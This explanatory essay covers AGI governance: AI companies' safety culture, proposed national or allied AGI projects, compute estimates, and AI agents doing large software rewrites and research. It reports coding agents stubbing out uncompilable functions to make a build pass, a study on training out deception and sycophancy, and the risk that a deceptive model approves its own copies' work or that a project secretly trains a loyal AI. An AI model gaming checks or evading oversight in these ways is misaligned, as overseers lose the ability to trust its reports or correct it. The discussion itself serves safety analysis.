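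A dispute over staffing made OpenAI's intentions harder to judge. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, and had described this as streamlining before a sale of shares. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Specialists may well assess each risk better that way, but a model that uses hacking skills to get round a biological safeguard would involve two teams, and much would then depend on how well Jain's office coordinates them.

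### Can a company learn to be careful?

Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the online forum LessWrong, had predicted this kind of difficulty in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023). Several companies planned to increase AI's abilities one step at a time, using weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe. At each step somebody would ask whether the next model was safe to run, and the company would pause if it was not. While most critics asked whether the technical methods would work, Arnold assumed they would and asked whether a company could follow the plan.

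Arnold gave several reasons for doubt. Careful work is slow and irritating, so employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways round the rules. Warning signs are subtle, and people are slow to notice something that would force them to abandon a major plan. Managers find it awkward to keep hundreds of people idle, and staff who fear for their jobs will press for the work to resume. Researchers who disagree with a pause can continue their work at another company. He concluded that a company must make being ready to stop one of its top three priorities, and that a small company should stay small until it has such a culture.

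Arnold drew a comparison with *high-reliability organisations*, which do complex and dangerous work with very few accidents. The standard examples are nuclear power stations, air-traffic control and aircraft carriers. He noted that carriers manage this with crews that include 18-year-olds with six months' training, so constant turnover need not make an organisation unsafe. Researchers at Berkeley who studied carriers in the 1980s found that even the most junior person on the flight deck had a duty to halt flights if they saw a danger, without first asking a superior. The navy did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong. At OpenAI in September 2026, a run continued for hours after an employee acknowledged an alert.

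Hospitals are a less encouraging example. Some American hospitals began copying the methods of high-reliability organisations around 2007. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in and around Iowa, reported a large fall in serious accidents, but this took about eight years, and Arnold was unsure whether to believe the figures. Hospital staff can also see their mistakes more easily than AI researchers can, because a patient who gets the wrong drug soon falls ill. Biological laboratories may be the closest comparison. A former laboratory worker told Arnold that staff did as little safety work as they could get away with, and that managers argued for the least strict category their experiments could fit.

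A company that had started such an eight-year change when Arnold wrote would not finish until 2031. Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, has put the chance of a minimal form of AGI before 2028 at more than half, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

One reply to Arnold is that engineering can replace some of the culture. Control Room works even if the people running an experiment would rather continue, and a computer can block all internet access without relying on staff to keep following a rule. But somebody still has to decide to stop the experiment, and the gap in September was in a technical barrier that staff had trusted.

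The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic than Arnold. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have accidents however careful their staff are, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and failures spread faster than people can respond. Adding safeguards helps only if they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If a shared flaw defeats all three once in a thousand attempts, joint failure is about a thousand times as common. A capable model makes joint failure more likely because it can search for shared flaws.

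OpenAI partly agrees with Perrow. In September 2026 it called safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each generation of models brings new abilities, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). A carrier crew practises the same landing thousands of times, but AI company staff have to supervise a new model every few months, and what they learned about the last one may not apply.

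No company can solve the problem of competition internally. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He called for mandatory national requirements and, in the meantime, voluntary standards shared between companies, including rules on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules because any that held it back would also hold back its rivals.

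Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to create shared standards and inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have closed them all. They had an advantage that AI companies lack, because most were local monopolies selling electricity at regulated prices. An operator that shut down a plant for repairs did not lose its customers to a less careful operator.

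## Could one government, or several together, run an AGI project?

Private companies would still build AGI under the shared rules that OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants. Others think a government should run the project, alone or with allies, or that the companies should at least have very different owners.

### Five designs

| Design | Owner | Staff | Secrecy | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | The government, or companies under contract to it | Vetted researchers, probably at remote sites | High | Officials answerable to the president and Congress |
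| Allied partnership | Companies in a joint venture with the US government | A few hundred core researchers from the leading companies | High, with secrets shared among allies | A government chain of command, with some influence for the allies |
| Apollo-style programme | No single owner; the government funds many bodies | Universities, companies and federal laboratories | Low, apart from protecting the most capable models | Civilian agencies and Congress |
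| "CERN for AI" | Member states jointly | Researchers from the member states | Hard to maintain | The member governments |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Company employees | Commercial, plus any security rules the host government sets | Boards, shareholders and the host government |

The congressional commission that called for a national AGI project in 2024 proposed something close to ordinary defence purchasing. It wanted multi-year contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the government's top priority rating for their supplies. It did not specify who would staff or run the project.

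Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, tried to fill those gaps for Gladstone AI, an American consultancy. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and data-centre builders, about a project to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. Researchers told them that a single idea that one expert could explain to another in ten minutes might make training ten times as efficient. Harris and Harris therefore wanted the research moved to new sites far from cities, where spies would find it harder to eavesdrop. They also wanted investigators to monitor employees' communications and check their families and travel. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't check some of the report's strongest claims, such as its claim that China has almost certainly penetrated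 every leading American AI company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and work with the Defense Department as Boeing does. He also expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and thought the Senate might confirm the project's senior officials.

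Aschenbrenner also wanted allies to take part, including Britain, where DeepMind is based, and Japan and South Korea, which help supply chips. He based this on the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without both governments' consent. He proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries if they gave up building it themselves.

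The opposite approach is an open civilian programme. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo as a model because they think people distrust secret, military technology. They believe nuclear power never recovered from its association with the bomb. Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, build power stations and shared datasets, and pay for research methods that companies neglect. This might do a lot of good, but it would lack Apollo's single, visible goal.

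### Sharing ownership between countries

Several writers have proposed a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that member governments would fund and control together. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that this might be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to rival powers. But a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would struggle to stop them from passing on its secrets. CERN does not have this problem because it publishes its results.

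A joint laboratory also would not stop anyone from competing with it. For there to be only one AGI project in the world, every capable country would also have to give up its own project and ban private ones. Governments willing to agree to that might accept several other arrangements too, so the agreement not to compete would matter more than the laboratory.

One variant is modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in the 1960s to build a satellite communications network. Members' votes were roughly proportional to their investment and use of the network, and they earned a return, which gave them a commercial reason to stay. However, the Soviet Union still built a rival network, Intersputnik.

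Bostrom prefers to leave AGI development to one or more companies that would sell shares internationally to private investors and governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the work and could vet staff, but would promise not to seize the companies. To make that promise harder to break, the companies could put data centres in several countries. They could also design the data centres to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending coded messages of approval.

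One of Bostrom's arguments is about fairness, since a project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compared the alternatives using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. It is 0.96 for an American project, even if every American had an equal stake, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. That difference is small, and in his model people without savings would own nothing directly, although taxes and pension funds might spread some of the gains.

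Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 brought its ownership a little closer to Bostrom's model, but its founders can still outvote the new shareholders on most matters. Bostrom's illustration includes founder shares with extra votes, though he wants both control and profit to be widely distributed. The hardest part would be getting the government to keep its promise not to seize the company. A government that came to see AGI as decisive in war would have strong reason to break that promise, and foreign shareholders would mostly have to rely on American courts.

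### How large could a national project be?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much compute a determined American government could gather for one training run. The bomb project cost about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. They used the larger figure in this calculation:

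Training compute = spending on hardware × computing speed per dollar × length of run × share of full speed achieved

The estimate assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the time, did about 22 billion calculations a second per dollar, and the estimate assumes that figure would improve by 30% a year. It also assumes that using less precise numbers would double the speed. A training run lasting 100 days at 40% of full speed would then perform about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations.

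As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, which came to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10^29 calculations. Their final estimate was 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times the most used for any model by mid-2025. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this power by using gas-fired plants already planned and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put government orders first.

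These figures assume plentiful money, political support and no war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Chip prices would probably rise if the government tried to buy so many at once. Engineers would also need time for smaller test runs, which more money couldn't shorten much.

Private spending has since overtaken the budget that Berg and Ho imagined. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest roughly $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. That is about 2% of American GDP, more than twice Apollo's peak share. The comparison is loose, because the four companies compete with one another, build some of their data centres abroad and use many of their chips to serve customers. Still, another $244 billion from a government would no longer transform the industry's budget.

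A government could combine the chips. Berg and Ho estimated that putting existing compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress in scale forward by about a year. The government would have to take much of that compute from companies that use it to earn money, which Groves never had to do with uranium.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

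Secrecy could not stop other countries from learning how to build AI models, because researchers have published the main methods since 2017. Chessen and Martell think that trying to keep these methods secret would fail and would slow American research. Harris and Harris are more concerned with future discoveries, which companies now publish less often. Keeping those secret could preserve a lead of some months, though probably not for long.

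Theft is a more serious problem for AI than it was for the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and factories to make plutonium. Someone who steals a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. This strengthens the argument for government security, even if most of the underlying science is public.

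Staffing would be difficult. A senior researcher at one leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such companies were foreign-born, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. This was one person's estimate, but it fits MacroPolo's figures on where top researchers took their first degrees. A rule allowing only American citizens would exclude many of the people the project would need.

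The bomb project relied on foreign-born scientists too, including Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. But wartime rules made it hard for its workers to change jobs, whereas an AI researcher who disliked constant monitoring in a remote town could join a start-up or a company overseas. Harris and Harris suggest expanding a programme that lets American national laboratories employ foreigners and give them limited access to secrets. They also expect many of the best researchers to accept the conditions because they see superintelligence as a calling. That may be true of some, but many researchers have changed employer for better pay or more freedom.

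Unlike atomic bombs, AI has private customers, who pay a great deal for it. A government that took over the companies would have to compensate shareholders and decide who could go on using the products. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to follow once the danger has passed, as the 707 airliner followed Boeing's bombers, but that sequence would be hard to repeat because AI already has civilian customers. The government could instead buy AI from private industry and keep only the final military uses secret, as it does with most military technology.

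An AGI project would also have no clear end point like the Manhattan Project's test explosion in New Mexico, so officials might disagree about when to end its emergency powers. Its managers would have a reason to argue that the decisive step was still ahead.

### When a crash programme would make sense

Some of these objections may matter less as AGI gets closer. Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that AGI research could reach a *runway*, a stage at which scientists understand the remaining steps well enough for a large, fast programme to shorten the work greatly. Extra money mostly pays for more guesses until that stage, when it starts to pay for engineering, as it did once physicists had calculated that a bomb needed only a small amount of uranium-235.

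DARPA's attempt to schedule inventions in its Strategic Computing programme supports the first half of this argument. If Sutskever is right that current methods are not enough, a national AGI project that started now could repeat DARPA's mistake on a much larger scale.

If the route is clear, though, private investors can see it too. In 1942 no company would have paid for three unproven ways of making bomb material, but AI companies already raise enormous sums to test their ideas. A clear runway therefore supports a crash programme, but it doesn't show that a government has to run it. The best reasons for government control would be security, caution or command over a weapon, and each depends on how the project is run.

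Levin and Maas also warned that governments might become much less open and cooperative once they believed a runway existed. Countries that wanted a treaty would therefore do better to negotiate before they agreed that AGI was within reach.

### One project or several?

A single American or allied project would remove the race between Western companies, which is one reason they find it hard to slow down. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether this would make AGI safer. It points out that teams inside one project can also race each other, and that rival companies have reasons to expose each other's faults. Rules could restrain several projects without merging them.

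China's response is harder to predict. Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A government that created the project to beat China would also find a pause hard to defend.

Security doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four companies has a 10% chance a year of losing its best model to spies, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses a model is about 34% a year, so a single project would be safer even if its risk were three times that of any one company. But a government could help all four companies improve their security, and a project with many more staff would give spies more people to approach. There are no good public estimates of the real risks.

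Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would face no Western competitor able to detect that its managers had secretly trained an AI to be loyal to them. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Its leaders would work closely with the president, which would partly merge two centres of power. Forethought thinks this raises the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship, and has seen no proposed safeguards robust enough to prevent either.

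Aschenbrenner shares this fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders more than company boards. OpenAI's board, for example, failed to remove Altman. But the government safeguards work partly because a ruler needs other people's cooperation. If AI systems replaced most soldiers and officials, fewer people could refuse.

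Forethought concludes, with little confidence, that one project would probably be worse. Its staff put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who thought that risk was much higher, and that only a single project could pause long enough to reduce it, could reasonably accept more danger from concentrated power.

It also suggests an arrangement between the two, in which a central project would do only the most expensive training and safety testing. It would then give several companies access to models slightly behind its best, which they would adapt and sell. This would keep some competition among the sellers, although the central project could still cut them off.

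### Building in the power to stop

A government that went ahead anyway would have to decide who could stop the project. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse proposed seven safety features for an American project, based partly on interviews with specialists. The most important is a board of technical experts to which Congress would give the legal power to block the training of a new model or an increase in what a model may do. By contrast, the Interim Committee of 1945 could only advise on the use of the atomic bomb.

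To keep the board promptly informed, technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a channel that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert senior officials. In its first year it cut the time that urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff and leaders could both order an emergency pause, and a dissenting researcher could have a representative argue the case anonymously.

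To control risk inside the project, auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work, and the board would set limits on AI systems that do research themselves. To deal with other countries, one group would plan for events such as a stolen model or a threatened attack, and another would develop ways to verify an international agreement.

Harris and Harris add that overseers should speak to researchers directly, because some companies now use policy staff to filter what officials hear. They also suggest that no one should be allowed to use a highly persuasive AI alone. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for deciding in advance which choices need an elected leader's approval, although a launch crew can take far fewer actions than someone instructing a superintelligence.

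Rules like these would work only if the president and Congress kept respecting them after the project became powerful. Secrecy would make it even harder for the public to check whether they did than to check the work of OpenAI's safety committee.

### What governments had set up by late 2026

In October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", the American government's most visible new AI body, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) describes its role as coordinating federal policy, which is more modest than its name suggests. The announcement followed a voluntary accord under which AI companies would largely police themselves.

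According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Super Intelligence Force will not work as a research laboratory and has 120 days to produce a report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says its reported charter includes studying whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. That would fall far short of running the laboratories. Some Democrats in Congress have criticised the force as no substitute for binding protections.

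The Genesis Mission does pay for technical work. Trump launched it in November 2025, and officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in science. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026), which leads it, aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Companies in its consortium contribute compute and access to their models, so the government is partly a user of the frontier companies' work. In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects in areas such as fusion, rare-earth elements and enzyme design, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).

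Funding for the Genesis Mission is small by the industry's standards. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion. The total is a little over 1% of what the four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A draft Senate bill would provide at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that a decade-long effort could not reach its full scale without Congress.

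In August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) also announced its own family of *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, for science. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, a small American AI company. This is closer to building AI than anything the Super Intelligence Force does, but the aim is a shared scientific tool, not the most capable general model.

Its computers could support serious AI research, but they are not on the scale of a national AGI project. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts their total power use at about 230 megawatts, roughly 3% of the 7.4 gigawatts in Berg and Ho's estimate. They are also spread across several laboratories, where scientists need them for other work.

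European plans lean the same way. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for several "AI gigafactories", large data centres that public and private investors would pay for together, and compared the partnership to CERN. Companies and scientists would use the centres to develop their own models, so the Commission would supply compute rather than run an AGI project. Each centre would have about 100,000 advanced chips, compared with the equivalent of 27 million in Berg and Ho's American project.

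## Do AI agents remove the need for thousands of specialists and decades of work?

A national AGI project would have to recruit thousands of researchers and persuade many of them to live under guard. The project would need far fewer people if AI agents could do most of the work. In 2026, agents took days or months to finish several software projects that would have taken teams of engineers a year or more. It is less clear that they can do the same for research.

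### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models translated a 535,496-line program from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. It had suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many of a kind that Rust prevents. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and supervised the translation, estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he was writing about his employer's product.

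Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating each Zig pattern into Rust. He tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest point, 64 agents were working in groups of four. One agent in each group wrote the code, two looked for faults and one made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.

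The agents needed supervision. About two minutes into the main run, some began undoing each other's unfinished work because they shared one copy of the code. Sumner banned the commands responsible and later spread the agents over four copies. When he asked them to make the program compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. He stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

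The Rust version passed all of Bun's tests before Sumner adopted it, but it introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Anthropic's coding tool switched to the new version in June. In July the new version was still in public testing and had been through 11 more rounds of security review. Passing the tests therefore took eleven days, but finishing the product took longer.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) judges that a rewrite this size was not affordable before agents. Toub, quoted in Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026), estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, and credited the work "primarily" to one developer. The rest of the team kept adding features in the meantime. InfoQ's *Github Migrates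 Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite took about 14.5 weeks and 128 separately submitted batches of changes.

Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Those headlines left out the people who reviewed the changes and the team that had built the original runtime.

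### The old program as an answer key

Software companies used to avoid rewrites. The programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make" (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Sumner had ruled out rewriting Bun by hand because it would have meant a year without fixes or new features.

A rewrite suits agents because somebody has already designed the program, and the old version gives the right answers. Bun's tests were written in neither Zig nor Rust, so they could check the Zig and Rust versions equally well. The suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.4 million individual checks. An agent could change the code, run the tests and try again without asking anyone whether it had succeeded.

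*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a tool for Anthropic's coding agent that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results. The tool also inserts faults to find out whether the tests catch them. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) had a model translate a coding agent's 648,000 lines of Rust into Python. They used a looser standard, measuring each round of fixes by the new version's scores on public tests of coding agents.

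Benington estimated that most of the labour in a large program goes into specifications and testing. A rewrite inherits the specification, and often the tests, so most of that work is already done. Sumner estimates that agents cut 36 person-months to about 0.4, a factor of roughly 100. Under Brooks's formula, a gain that large requires 99% of the effort to be accidental labour. That is believable when the design is finished, but it is weak evidence of how much agents would speed up work on a system that nobody has designed yet.

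Even some rewrites lack a good way to check that the new code behaves correctly. Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line system in months. Part of the difficulty, Osmani (2026) explains in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, is that the code of an old system no longer fully describes how it behaves, and other teams may depend on behaviour that nobody wrote down. Many government and banking systems have neither the unusually thorough tests nor the original author that Bun had.

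### Does Brooks's argument apply to agents?

Agents nearly eliminate the work of training newcomers, one of the reasons Brooks gave for not adding people to a late project. A new copy of a model can read the project's guide in seconds, and no experienced colleague has to stop to teach it.

Communication still takes effort. If 64 agents all had to coordinate with one another, they would form 2,016 pairs. Sumner's 16 groups of four contained only 96 pairs, and the groups needed little communication with each other because they worked on different files. The arrangement resembles Brooks's surgical teams, except that a written guide replaces the meetings between surgeons.

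Few jobs are as easy to divide as a translation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent. In flat groups, every agent exchanged messages with every other. In planner-and-worker teams, one agent divided the task, checked the workers' results and combined them. Isolated agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them.

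The table shows how much each arrangement changed the single agent's success rate, in relative terms.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Isolated agents | Flat group | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
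| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Teams of agents did best on financial analysis because one agent could read a company's filings while others studied the news and the company's operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that have to happen in order. One team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, but only the crafting agent had anything useful to do. Brooks made the same distinction between work that can be divided among people, such as reaping wheat, and work that can't, such as bearing a child.

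Adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds, teams of agents will be worth using on fewer tasks as models improve. The pattern is rough, since the statistical model behind it explained less than 40% of the variation in results. The software tests used only 20 problems for each combination, so the small differences in that row may be due to chance.

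The flat group did better at web research, office tasks and Minecraft, while the planner did better at financial analysis and slightly better at fixing software. Teams also used more tokens, which AI companies charge for. Compared with a single agent, isolated agents used 58% more, flat groups 263% more, planner-and-worker teams 285% more, and hybrids, which had a planner and some direct messages between workers, 515% more. Teams did best on financial analysis, but even there the planner's team used about twice as many tokens per correct answer as one agent did, if its overhead on that task was typical.

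These experiments don't test whether more agents finish sooner, because each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent. A company in a hurry can pay for far more steps, as Sumner did, and accept the waste. Commercial software projects make the same trade-off when they hire larger teams, but extra agents cost much less than extra engineers and can be shut down when the job is done.

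### How mistakes spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. Their estimate was 17.2 times the single agent's level for isolated agents, 7.8 times for flat groups and 4.4 times for teams with a planner, which could catch mistakes before combining the results. But the teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and the estimate of extra work did not help predict success once the researchers allowed for other factors.

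Agents can also agree on a mistake. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models agreed almost completely and rarely corrected an early error, while smaller models stayed more independent. A capable model writes a more persuasive justification, so the others are more likely to defer to it. This is a position paper, but it supports Sumner's decision to hide the writer's reasoning from the reviewers.

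Sumner's reviewers were still copies of the model that wrote the code. Most of the 19 faults they missed came from expressions that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently, and every copy might make that sort of mistake. Different models, or people, would probably miss different faults.

### Choosing problems and judging research

Agents can do some research as well as write code, provided there is a way to score the results. If they could only write code, an AGI company would still need researchers to decide what to build.

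In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

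The agents' best methods reduced the targeted faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

Anthropic says it chose this work partly because public tests already exist for faults such as deception. On problems without such tests, people have to judge the results, and flawed judgement could let an agent's errors through. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. People chose the ten faults, and an agent working this way would not detect a new kind of misbehaviour that no test measures.

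Judging an idea before anyone has tried it is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The researchers discussed disagreements and could revise their scores, and the final test kept only pairs on which they felt strongly. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

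With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60%, so the apparent decline between August and November may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the models and the people. But Baig and colleagues measured agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to find out which were best, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could also score badly.

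Judgement becomes more important as ideas become easier to produce. If agents write a thousand proposals and a company has enough chips to test twenty, progress depends on whoever picks the twenty. OpenAI's chief scientist and head of research already make such choices for about 300 projects, and agents could give them many more to consider.

Someone also has to answer for what agents produce, which limits how far a company can shrink, because a person can honestly vouch for only so much code. Microsoft let a coding agent work for ten months on .NET, which many other programs depend on. The agent submitted 878 sets of changes, and the human team accepted 535 of them (61%). The team says it keeps "full ownership for everything we ship". Its members can explain a failure to customers and change how they work, and their employer can hold them responsible.

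So far, the companies with the best agents have not shrunk. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. By making work cheaper, agents may have made more projects worth attempting, so a company can use them heavily and still hire.

### Two years or several decades?

How long an AGI project would need depends on how close AGI is. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". In November, Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Legg's minimal version would do the mental work that people can typically do, while Hassabis means a system with the full range of human abilities. To test for that, Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. Both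 men founded DeepMind, so they know the research well but also benefit from optimism about it.

Others expect a longer wait. Sutskever thinks something important will still be missing after further scaling, and nobody can plan when a discovery will happen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that language models don't learn on the job as an employee does, and put the chance of AI that could do so by 2032 at 50%. Sumner's account partly supports Patel, because when agents took bad shortcuts, Sumner had to rewrite their instructions. But one correction to a shared guide or prompt changed how all the later agents worked, which is a way around the problem.

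Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that automated researchers would speed up progress less than many people expect, because research also needs experiments, which require compute. By Brooks's formula, if waiting for experiments takes up half of a project's time, agents that did all the other work instantly would only double its pace. Choosing better experiments could raise that limit, so the results on judging proposals matter to the forecast.

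In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to change the economy over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They could be right even if Hassabis is right about when AGI arrives, since their argument is mostly about adoption.

The 2025 arguments for a long wait look weaker after a year in which agents took over so much software work. But agents' success at tasks that a test can score is limited evidence of how they will do at research that no test can score yet. Legg's estimate leaves a 35% chance that even minimal AGI will not arrive before 2028, which is too high to justify planning for a short project.

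### What would still need looking after

Building AGI would not end the work. Los Alamos still exists, with well over 10,000 staff, largely because the United States has to keep its nuclear weapons working safely.

Software also needs continual maintenance. After adopting the Rust version of Bun, Sumner's team set up a system that feeds random inputs to parts of the program around the clock. When the system finds a fault, an agent proposes a fix and a person reviews it. Agents could do nearly all such work on an AGI system, but fewer people might then understand the system. Osmani mentions the view that a codebase becomes a legacy system as soon as an agent adds code whose individual decisions nobody on the team made. If that is right, an institution would have to train people to understand the system, because they would no longer learn by building it.

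A laboratory would have to protect a model for as long as a stolen copy could do harm. If the chance of theft were 1% each year, the chance of at least one theft in thirty years would be 26%. Older models may become less dangerous as defences improve, but somebody would have to judge when to stop guarding each one.

Oversight would be the hardest work to delegate to AI agents. Agents can check each other, but if they share a flaw they may all miss the same problem, and a deceptive model could approve its own copies' work. People outside the project would need the access, expertise and legal power to stop it, and others would eventually have to replace them. Agents that speed up a project could increase the number of oversight specialists it needs, because there would be more to check.
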